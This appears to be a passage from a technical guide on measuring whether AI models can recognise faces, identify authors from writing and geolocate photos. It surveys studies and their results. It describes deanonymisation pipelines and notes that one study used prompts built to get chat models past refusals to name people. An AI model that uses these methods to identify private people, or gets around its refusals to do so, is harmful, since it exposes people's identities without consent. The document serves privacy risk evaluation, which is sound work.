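| CLIP-L/14, higher resolution | 63.5% | 69.0% | 70.7% | 30.9% |

On the largest collection, BLIP-2 missed half of the true matches, while AdaFace missed fewer than 1 in 100. BLIP-2 could still be useful to someone willing to check through false matches. In a gallery of 100,000 people, a false match rate of 0.01% gives about 10 false matches per search, and the right person would be among the results about half the time.

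The effect of the crop shows that OpenCLIP and CLIP use more than the face. With the widest crop, OpenCLIP beat AdaFace, which is designed for tightly cropped faces. Hair and ears belong to the person, but a matching background may only show that two photographs come from the same event. Testers should therefore report results for both a tight crop, which better measures face recognition, and a loose one, which is closer to what a user would submit.

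General models also capture some information that specialized face recognition models miss. Adding BLIP-2's similarity scores to AdaFace's on IJB-B, a harder collection of photographs and video frames, raised the share of true matches found from 72.6% to 83.3% at a false match rate of 0.0001%. Adding them to ArcFace's scores raised the share much less, from 81.3% to 82.6%.

### Why caption-trained models do better on faces

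CLIP learns from captioned images, and names in the captions reward it for telling faces apart. DINOv2 learns from images alone, so it lacks this signal. *FRoundation* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2024) compared the two on equal numbers of matching and non-matching face pairs, where chance accuracy is 50%. On the LFW dataset, the largest DINOv2 model scored 80.3% and the largest CLIP model scored 96.3%. A small network trained on labelled faces scored 99.7%.

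However, DINOv2's developers had blurred identifiable faces in its training images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions. The original DINO did even worse in the 41-model benchmark, but it is older and learned from far fewer images. Captions alone are not enough, since ALIGN was trained with over a billion of them and found only half of the matches on LFW. To isolate the effect of captions, someone would have to train two models on the same unblurred photographs, one with captions and one without.

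The gap shrinks quickly with fine-tuning. Chettaoui and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The table shows average accuracy over five face collections for the smallest published version of each model.

| Starting point | No fine-tuning | 1,000 people (82,425 photographs) | About 10,000 people (490,623 photographs) |
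|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.6% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| DINOv2 | 64.7% | 87.1% | 90.9% |
| Random weights | – | 70.0% | 88.6% |

With labelled photographs of 1,000 people, DINOv2 came within four points of CLIP and was 17 points ahead of a network trained from scratch on the same photographs. Blurring faces in DINOv2's training data therefore did not stop it from learning features useful for faces. With four million labelled photographs, the large versions of DINOv2 and CLIP reached 96.0% and 95.6%, about as accurate as a large network trained from scratch (95.7%). Anyone with that many labelled faces gains little from a general model, so the extra risk from releasing one comes mainly from people who have only a few thousand photographs.

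DINOv3, a newer self-supervised model, can pair matching regions in different faces, such as eyes with eyes and mouths with mouths, without any face training. This doesn't show that it can recognize individuals, because pairing requires the representation of an eye to stay similar from person to person, while recognition requires it to differ. A model could pair every region correctly and still be unable to distinguish any two strangers. The regions are easiest to tell apart in a middle layer, which suggests that earlier layers should also be tested for information about identity. The face-matching tests described above used the models' final representations and may have missed such information.

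### Asking a chat model to compare two faces

Many chat models can take images as input, so a tester can check whether they recognize faces by asking them. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave 27 open models pairs of faces and asked, "Are these two images of the same person?" The models had to answer yes or no, and half of the pairs showed the same person.

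| Model | LFW | AgeDB-30 | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist network (IResNet-50) | 99.8% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 66.0% | 81.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | 90.1% | 55.7% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Nine of the 27 models averaged within half a point of 50%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50.00% on all six collections, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Its image component comes from CLIP. When Sony and colleagues compared that component's representations directly, however, they found 91.7% of the true matches on LFW with 1% false matches. The information enters LLaVA but does not affect its answers, at least with this prompt. An auditor who only asked questions would have called the model harmless, even though anyone with the weights could have used it to match faces.

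A graded answer may reveal more than a yes or no, as with the audio models described earlier. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes prompting models such as Gemma4-31B and Qwen3-VL-8B for a similarity score from 0 to 1.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups. On a collection designed to measure these differences, Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 76.7% of pairs of white faces but only 60.4% of pairs of African faces, while the specialist scored 99.3% and 98.3%. A test on mostly white celebrities would overstate how well Qwen2-VL-7B works on everyone else.

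The wording of the question also affects accuracy. In their comparison with specialists, Sony and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, 200 pairs from LFW, half of which AdaFace had misjudged. When the prompt included AdaFace's verdict and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o was right on only 16 of the 100 misjudged pairs. With a neutral question, it was right on all 200 pairs.

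A perfect score on LFW may overstate a model's ability to compare faces. Many of the people are public figures, so GPT-4o may have recognised both faces and compared the names. Some of AdaFace's errors also came from faulty cropping, which is easy to see in the whole picture. On 4,000 difficult pairs from another collection, IJB-S, GPT-4o was right on 80.7% of the same-person pairs and 68.3% of the different-person pairs. xAI's Grok-4 scored 91.3% and 25.9%, so it judged about three-quarters of the different-person pairs to be the same person. AdaFace got all the different-person pairs wrong, but the researchers had chosen those pairs because AdaFace gave them high similarity scores. On a broader set of IJB-S pairs, adding the chat models' scores to AdaFace's did not improve the results.

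### Choosing a name from a million

The naming tests described earlier gave CLIP at most 1,000 names to choose from. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon (2025) used about a million names, mostly from Wikipedia's list of living people. The photographs came from VGGFace2, which covers roughly 8,000 well-known people.

For each photograph, CLIP scored a caption such as "A photo of John Doe" for every name in the list and picked the name with the highest score. Webster and Furon combined the results over many photographs of the same person. They accepted the leading name only if it was far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise named nobody. Requiring a larger lead means fewer people are named, but with fewer mistakes. The table shows the share of people named when 95% or 99.5% of the accepted names were correct.

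| Model | Training images | All photographs, 95% right | All photographs, 99.5% right | 10 photographs, 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 47.4% | 32.5% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 41.9% | 23.2% | 34.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 38.6% | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp, faces blurred | 29.8% | 16.5% | 25.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, faces blurred | 24.9% | 1.9% | 13.2% |

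"All photographs" means several hundred per person on average, but the strongest model did nearly as well with ten. Model size did not predict the results well, contrary to the expectation that larger models can name more people. ViT-B/32, the smallest model in the table, did better than the much larger ViT-H/14 trained on the same images. The figures for 99.5% are unstable because a few confident mistakes can rule out most of a model's answers.

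A short list of names can make a model look better at recognising people than it is. Names often suggest a person's sex and origin, so if only one name on the list fits the face, the model can choose it without recognising anyone. Webster and Furon suggest that this happened in tests with fewer names, and that a long, varied list makes it less likely. Testers who need a short list can use names that would suit the person equally well.

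The researchers also tested whether the models relied on faces to name people. In a separate run at 95% precision, ViT-G/14 named 44.8% of people from the original photographs, 25.9% from tight crops of the face and 0.03% when heavy blurring hid the face. The face was therefore essential, although hair and other surroundings helped. A ViT-L/14 model trained on blurred faces fell from 36.3% to 2.1% with tight crops and 0.25% when faces were blurred. It seems to have needed both the face and its surroundings, which suggests that the blurring in its training data weakened its ability to recognize faces without removing it.

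CLIP cannot write names, but another model can propose them. Webster and Furon repeatedly adjusted a language model, Mistral-7B, so that its captions scored higher with CLIP for one person's photographs and lower for other people's. The right profession usually appeared in the captions first. The right name appeared among roughly 50 suggestions per person for 9% to 13% of people, depending on the CLIP model. A list of candidate names therefore makes it easier to identify a face with CLIP, but identification is sometimes possible without one.

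### Celebrities and everyone else

The best evidence on how far these results apply to people who are not famous comes from *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026). It used CLIP to put names to the output of specialist face-recognition networks, which contain no information about names themselves.

The researchers ran the same photographs through a specialist model and CLIP, which gave representations a and c respectively. They then found the matrix W that minimises Σ ‖(a − μ_a)W − (c − μ_c)‖², where μ_a and μ_c are the averages of a and c. This takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. For a new face, they used (a − μ_a)W + μ_c to estimate CLIP's representation, and compared the estimate with CLIP's representations of 500 celebrity names. None of the people in the test had appeared in the photographs used to find W.

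CLIP picked the right name 88.7% of the time from the photographs and 63.0% of the time from the converted output of the best specialist network, compared with 0.1% for a random matrix. Accuracy depended heavily on the specialist, and was only 16.7% with ArcFace's output. If an organisation stores face representations without names or pictures, an outsider who can run the same specialist network may therefore still be able to identify the people.

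The rate depends heavily on exposure. Rubab and colleagues used the number of photographs of a person in LFW as a rough measure of how often that person appears on the web.

| Photographs in LFW | CLIP, from the photograph | CLIP, from the specialist's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% | 22.1% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% | 28.9% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| 51 or more | 87.1% | 95.2% |

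The trend is clear in both columns, but the last row probably includes only a handful of people, which may explain why the converted output did better there than the photographs. Even someone with a single photograph in LFW was prominent enough to appear in a web collection of named faces, so the first row likely overstates the risk to a private person.

Rubab and colleagues also ran an open-set test, in which they removed half of the test identities from the list and set a threshold at which CLIP wrongly named 1% of the photographs of the removed people. CLIP then correctly named 55.5% of the photographs of people still on the list. With the best specialist's output, the figure was 25.9%. Results with a complete list therefore overstate how well someone could identify a stranger from a photograph.

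Webster and Furon compared about 7,000 people whose names appeared more than ten times in LAION-2B's captions with about 1,000 whose names were rarer or absent. They set a cut-off for how consistently the model picked the right name, chosen so that only 1% of the second group reached it. With ViT-G/14, 60.8% of the first group reached it.

A general model should mostly fail to name private people, and matching their faces against labelled photographs is the greater risk. But the face collections used to measure matching consist largely of public figures, whom caption-trained models may have seen before. Sony and colleagues found that, at a false match rate of 0.01%, CLIP's true match rate fell from 86.5% on IJB-B to 29.8% on IJB-S, while AdaFace's fell only from 94.4% to 92.9%. CLIP may have seen fewer photographs of the people in IJB-S, which could explain its larger drop, but so could differences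 in image quality or in how each collection forms its pairs. A matching test on consenting volunteers with few public photographs would give a better estimate of the risk to private people.

### Naming by chat models

Chat models can name people in photographs without being given a list of candidate names. Webster and Furon gave four chat models one photograph of each of 4,000 people from VGGFace2, with prompts designed to get around refusals. They counted an attempt as a success if the right name was among the ten or so that the model returned, and then used CLIP to discard doubtful names.

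| Model | Right name among the suggestions | Named after the CLIP check, 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.4% | 4.9% |

Companies have since replaced all of these models. The newer evidence is less informative about overall rates, but it shows that recent models can differ sharply. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-14B named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photographs of each, Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, and Lionel Messi in none. The five celebrities tested are too few to estimate a rate, but failing on someone as famous as Messi suggests that the model has little ability to name faces. A tester cannot assume that a recent model has this ability just because an older one did.

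A model may also get a person's name right from the picture as a whole. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced each person's face in 132 well-known photographs of public figures with a synthetic one, then asked chat models who was in the picture. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, still named the original person in 62.1% of its answers. The highest rate among the 36 models in the study, which included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, was 72.7%.

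When shown only the new face, Kimi-K3 sometimes correctly classified it as not belonging to the named person. Yet when shown the whole photographs in those cases, it judged 63.6% of them to be authentic. Bao and colleagues conclude that recognising a famous picture can lead a model to report what it remembers about the picture instead of what it sees.

This seems to conflict with the finding that CLIP could name almost nobody once the face was blurred, but the difference probably lies in the photographs. VGGFace2 images show little beyond the head, while a famous news photograph has a podium, a crowd and a composition that the model may have seen many times with the same caption. To measure face recognition, testers should use unpublished photographs, with the consent of the people in them, and include versions with the face replaced, because if the model gives the same name for both versions,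 the name did not come from the face.

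## Testing for recognition of authors

A model can identify a text's author from style, such as punctuation and sentence rhythm, or from subject matter, such as a rare speciality. Which of these it used may not matter to a tester who only wants to know how many writers a model can identify, but it matters to a writer who wants to stay anonymous, because disguising one's style does little good if the topic reveals the name.

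### From counting words to naming writers

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, long relied on features that researchers chose by hand. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists several, including vocabulary richness, sentence patterns, and the frequencies of letter sequences and function words. Function words such as "the" and "of" are useful because they appear in texts on any subject.

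Burrows' Delta, a method from 2002, can identify an author from the frequencies of common words. For each common word i, the researcher calculates z_i = (f_i − m_i) / s_i, where f_i is the word's frequency in a text, and m_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of its frequency over all the texts. The distance between an anonymous text A and the known writing of an author B is the average of |z_i(A) − z_i(B)| over all the words, and the closest author is the best guess. The method can only compare authors whose writing the researcher already has, and stylometric tests often included only tens of authors.

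Language models made hand-chosen features unnecessary, but the first tests still gave the model candidates to choose from. In AIDBench, a 2024 benchmark by Wen and colleagues, a model compares one text with a set of others and picks those by the same author. Zhang and Zhang report results for this approach with Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba. When the candidate texts came from two authors, the model's first choice was right for 66.7% of blog posts and 70.0% of research papers. With five authors, it was still right for 66.7% of blog posts but only 13.3% of papers, which is no better than guessing.

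AIDBench tests matching, so the model never has to name an author. Hicke and Mimno's test on novelists, described earlier, did require names, but their Llama model succeeded mainly with very famous writers. In 2026, people began to report that newer models could name living writers from unpublished work.

### Piper's test and what an anecdote can show

The journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished political column into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, and asked who had written them. As Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the model named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) dates the test to April 2026. Piper had turned off the app's memory and got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API,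 so the model probably did not take her name from her account.

Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review, a 15-year-old college application essay and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude recognised from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes himself as a very minor internet personality, but Claude reliably named him too.

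A well-controlled anecdote can show that a model can name at least one person, but not how many people are at risk. Piper has published a great deal, and people whom a model fails to identify have less reason to write about the test. Piper also tested some friends who had published little under their own names, and Claude could not identify them.

An anecdote also doesn't show how often the model gives the same name wrongly. One of Piper's readers suggested that the model had learned from her earlier tests that she was a likely answer to this kind of question. This fits one of her own results, in which Claude was given a friend's messages from a chat group and wrongly named Piper and another member of the group. Piper attributes the error to friends picking up each other's habits of style. To measure how often the model makes this error, a tester would have to give it texts by many writers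 similar to Piper and count how often it answered "Kelsey Piper".

Small clues can also affect the model's guess. Another reader could not reproduce Piper's result at first, because the model was choosing from a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. Once the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Claude knows who you are* suggested that British English had narrowed the candidates to the few British writers in one online community.

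### One text and no list

Desai and colleagues went beyond such anecdotes and measured how often models could identify an author. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, a confidence level and the evidence for the answer. The model had no tools, web access, candidate names or writing samples.

The study used 18,677 texts in six collections. One private collection held 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020, and another held 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The other four held texts published after 22 September 2026: journal reviews signed by their authors, papers on language processing, stories, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The researchers removed bylines and other direct identifiers but kept in-text citations.

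The table shows the share of texts for which each of five models named the right author. The models are Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For journal reviews and papers, the table leaves out texts that Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, labelled as AI-written.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
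|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews from six researchers (398) | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Journal reviews (789) | 39.3% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 24.1% | 9.9% |
| Papers (90) | 57.3% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Stories (206) | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

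Even with the list of ICML reviewers, someone guessing at random would be right only about 0.03% of the time. Fable 5.2 did best on every collection, and on Reddit it scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. The order of the other models depended on the kind of text, so results on one genre are a poor guide to results on another. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, beat Opus 5.5 on stories but did far worse on the six researchers' reviews.

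The comparison isn't entirely even. Each model ran at its default reasoning effort, which was high for Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek and medium for the other three, and more effort tends to help.

Giving Fable 5.2 a list of reviewers raised its score on a sample of ICML reviews from 55% to 76%, which shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing who might have written a text. Such lists are often public for peer review, and a whistleblower's employer would also have one.

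AI-written texts can make a model seem worse at naming people than it is. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those. Including them lowers its score from 39.3% to 21.4%. A tester who collects recent texts without screening them for AI writing may underestimate the model's ability.

Longer texts are generally easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Length may not be the whole reason, since well-known authors may also publish longer pieces. Cutting the same stories to several lengths would show how much length itself contributes.

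A user without the answer key can often tell from a model's stated confidence which answers to trust, but only with some models. On the recently published texts, 87% of Fable 5.2's answers with a stated confidence of at least 25% were right, compared with 76% for Opus 5.5 and just over half for Argon and Sol. DeepSeek's stated confidence was at least 25% for 72% of its answers, but only 7% of those were right. The Claude models' stated confidence tended to be lower than their accuracy. Fable 5.2's averaged 17% on texts where it was right 27% of the time, so a user who ignored every answer below 50% would discard many correct names.

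### Style or subject matter

Reviewers sometimes cite their own papers, which can reveal who they are without any analysis of style. Desai and colleagues found such citations in 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those 106 reviews and 17% of the rest.

Self-citation is a strong clue, but the model doesn't depend on it. Few reviews contained a self-citation, so about three-quarters of those that Fable 5.2 got right had none. The 17% is low partly because many of the reviews without self-citations were AI-written. Leaving those out raised Argon's accuracy on reviews without self-citations from 12.5% to 24.6%. Reviewers who cite themselves may also be better known, which would make self-citation look like a stronger clue than it is.

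The gap was smaller for papers. Fable 5.2 named an author for 72% of those that cited their authors' own work and 42% of the rest. The researchers did not report this split for the ICML reviews, so it is unclear how much self-citation contributed to the 55%.

The keyword test described earlier was part of a second control, which tested whether Opus 5.5 could name a paper's authors just by knowing who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled human-written and gave the model different amounts of each.

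| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | Named one of the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this problem? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this problem? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

The model gave two names each time, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if either was an author. The general topic is evidently not enough to identify an author. But the results don't show that the model recognises style, because each step adds both style and subject matter. An abstract describes the problem much more precisely than five keywords and is also in the authors' own words. The full text adds more of their prose, but also their methods, datasets and citations.

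The change of question may have widened the gap between the abstract and the full text. In the first two conditions, Opus 5.5 was told that it was not being asked who wrote the paper, so it might have named other specialists even if it suspected the real author. The gap is also only about eight papers.

A similar control on journal reviews is more informative. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2.0% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28.4% when given the review. The model was therefore not simply naming an expert on the paper's subject. However, a review also contains the reviewer's own interests and opinions. In one signed review, the reviewer described themselves as mainly a wellbeing researcher and discussed the long-run relationship between income and happiness. Fable 5.2 named this reviewer correctly, citing both points along with British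 spelling and slightly non-native syntax.

To separate style from subject matter, a tester has to change one and hold the other fixed. When another model reworded the texts to disguise their style, Opus 5.5 lost well over half of its accuracy on the six researchers' reviews but only about a tenth on papers, which suggests that content does more to identify who wrote a paper than who wrote a review. The opposite test keeps the author and changes the subject, as Piper did informally with her film review and her novel. A proper version would use many writers, each with texts on subjects they have never published on.

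The models' own explanations are weaker evidence. In its answers on ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was more often right when it referred to earlier research and technical reasoning, and more often wrong when it referred to the review's format (a correlation of −0.36). But a model may generate a reason after choosing a name. Piper found many of the explanations absurd. ChatGPT's explanation for her college essay was that it was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy.

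A model's explanation can be factually correct but unrelated to why it chose a name, so checking the facts isn't enough. Desai and colleagues used Argon with web search to check claims that four models made about ICML reviews, and Argon found support for about 96% of those it could assess. A better check is to delete the clue the model quoted and see whether its answer changes.

### Familiarity and exposure

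The clearest pattern is that models name people whose writing probably appeared often in their training data. The table sorts the Reddit comments by how much the commenter had posted in the same community over a year.

| Posts and comments in the past year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
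| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The same trend holds for published authors. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a book review site. It named the author of half the stories by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000.

Accuracy also varied widely between Reddit communities. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of comments in a group about the programming language C++, but only 13% in a group where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming discussions. A small group of regulars could also make guessing easier, since a model that recognises the community from the topic can name one of its most active members. A useful baseline would be the score from always naming each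 community's most active member.

To get the familiarity ratings mentioned earlier, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the ratings. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0.

The ratings probably work because a model that has learned almost nothing about a name will give it a low rating and will also have little to connect a text to that name. One model's ratings also help predict whom another model can name. Opus 5.5 named 35% of the journal reviewers whom Argon rated 1.5 or higher and 4.5% of the others, so the ratings seem to reflect how much there is to learn about a person, and not just the peculiarities of one model.

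For ICML reviewers, the researchers counted how often each name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of a person's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. The correlation was weaker for the number of papers the person had published (0.13) and for their citations (0.11).

People can estimate their risk by asking a model to rate their own names, but a low rating doesn't guarantee safety. Stevens found that Claude responded that it had no information about him and then recognised his writing. Argon rated most of the Reddit accounts it identified below 1.5, and they supplied 70 of its 126 correct answers. A model may have learned a style well without being able to give much information about the username attached to it.

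A high rating doesn't mean that the model can recognise the person's writing, either. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the usernames and communities of 565 Reddit users, had it imitate them, and then asked it who had written the imitations. Among the accounts it rated as familiar, it named the intended user at least once for 45% of those it had also identified from real comments, but for only 4% of the others. Opus 5.5 thus seems to have learned some usernames without learning how their owners write. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so the test doesn't show that they would fool a person.

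Models can also recognise AI-written text. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts, as many as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Asked which company's model wrote a text, Fable 5.2 answered correctly for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for 35% of texts from eight other companies. It named the exact model for 11%, and for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Exposure may explain part of the gap between companies, since the largest companies' models have produced much of the AI text online. Some smaller companies have also reportedly trained on the output of larger ones, which would make their models' writing harder to tell apart.

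### Systems that search or compare

A model that can't name a writer from memory may still identify them using a search engine or a set of candidates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested both approaches on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

The first test covered 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent, a model that can plan and use tools, then searched the web for the person. It found 226 of the 338 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. These users had not been hiding their identities, so they had probably revealed more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous.

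In the second test, the system started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. It compared embeddings of the profiles to find the 100 closest accounts, then used one language model to pick the most likely match and another to check the choice. At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, and an older method based on lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

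The system relies mainly on what people say about themselves and much less on how they write. In a separate test on Reddit discussions of films, Lermen and colleagues represented each user as a list of films and opinions, which removed nearly all traces of style. They then tried to match each user's activity in one film community with their activity in others. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

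Every person in these tests had a match to find, unlike in the open-set tests described earlier. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of answers that are right when only a fraction π of people have a match:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)U)

Suppose a system correctly identifies 50% of the people who have a match, links 1% of them to the wrong account, and also returns an account for 1% of the people who have no match. If everyone has a match, 98% of its answers are right. If only one person in 100 has a match, 33% are right. The system can raise this share by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, it could still find about 9% of those who do, with 90% of its answers right.

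Zhang and Zhang built DAS, a system that matches anonymous reviews written by the same person. Given one review, it searches a collection of 147,367 from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. It first compares embeddings to narrow the pool to 2,000. Then, in each of three rounds, Gemini 2.0 Flash compares the starting review with groups of ten and keeps the best two from each group, which reduces the pool to 400, then 80, then 16. The best review in each group gets 2 points in the first round, 10 in the second and 50 in the third, and the runner-up gets half as many. DAS repeats the three rounds five times with new groups and ranks the reviews by their total points.

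Nine reviewers tried the system on 25 cases and checked whether the results included other reviews they had written. The top five results included one in 28% of cases and the top 20 in 44%, compared with 0.13% for 20 reviews picked at random. Random choice is a weak baseline because people tend to review papers on similar subjects, so even a plain topic search would probably beat it. With only 25 cases, the true rate for the top 20 could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%.

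A third system, SALA, goes back to hand-made features. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used it to measure features such as average sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. The researchers then prompted GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with these numbers to estimate how likely it was that two news articles had the same author.

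Given one author and 500 of that person's articles, SALA reached an F1 score of 0.827. F1 combines the share of the author's articles that the system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.681 when it judged style without the numbers. When no author was specified, SALA looked for candidates through web search and the model's memory, and it never named the right author. A prepared database of authors and articles raised its first-choice accuracy to 7.8%.

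| Test | What the system has besides the query | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Nothing | A name from memory | 55% of ICML reviews |
| Lermen and colleagues, agent | Web search | A name from the web | 67% of users, with 90% of answers right |
| Lermen and colleagues, candidate pool | 89,000 accounts | An account | 45% of people, with 99% of answers right |
| Zhang and Zhang, DAS | Other anonymous reviews | Reviews by the same person | 28% of cases in the top five |
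| Zhang and Zhang, SALA | A database of authors and articles | A name from the database | 7.8% of articles |

These percentages can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in what the system receives and what it has to find. Only Desai and colleagues isolate what the model has stored about people. In the other tests, the identity can come from a web page, a candidate's profile or a database, so a system could identify someone who was absent from the model's training data. Stored knowledge may still help, because most models were probably trained on posts from Hacker News and Reddit.

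Failure in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of failure in the other. SALA's score of zero without a database came from a model that is now several generations old, and the search step missed the true author in 98.8% of cases before the model compared any articles. Someone auditing a new model should run the same texts with and without search and record the step at which each failure occurs.

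## Testing for recognition of places

A model that recognises places can estimate from a photograph alone where it was taken. In most tests, the model must give coordinates without a list of candidates, which makes them open-world naming tests. The tester measures the distance between each guess and the true location, then reports the median error and the share of guesses within fixed distances. *SpotAgent* (2026) uses the common thresholds of 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which range from the scale of a neighbourhood to that of a continent.

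Models with similar median errors can differ in how often they locate a photo precisely. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had median errors of 384 and 385 km. But Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 5, so Kimi K3 is the greater risk to someone who wants to keep an address private.

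The investigative group Bellingcat reports two scores (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). The first comes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of street scenes, and shows whether a model finds the right area. This score gives almost the same points to a guess 500 m away as to one 5 km away, so Bellingcat also reports a logarithmic score to show whether the model can find the street. On the logarithmic score, cutting an error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

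### Specialist systems and general models

Early systems for locating photos compared each photo with a large collection of photos whose locations were known. Others divided the Earth into cells and learned to predict which cell a photo came from. PIGEON, which Haas and colleagues published in 2024, started from CLIP and was then trained on labelled images to predict locations, so its ability did not arise by accident. Its developers kept the trained model private because of the ethical risks.

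General vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, mostly learn from captions and web pages that happen to mention places. The table compares both kinds on Im2GPS3k, a set of 3,000 Flickr photos. The GPT-4.1 figure comes from *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), and the GPT-5.2 figures come from *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

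| System | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known photos (2017) | 7.2% | 19.4% | 26.9% | 38.9% |
| PIGEON | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.1% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 37.8% | 48.8% | 62.2% |

The general models matched or beat PIGEON at short distances, but GPT-5.2 fell behind at long ones. This may be because general models can recognize many particular places, while PIGEON learned more systematically what each region looks like. The Flickr photos are also old and public, so some of them may have been in the general models' training data.

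### Three tests from 2025

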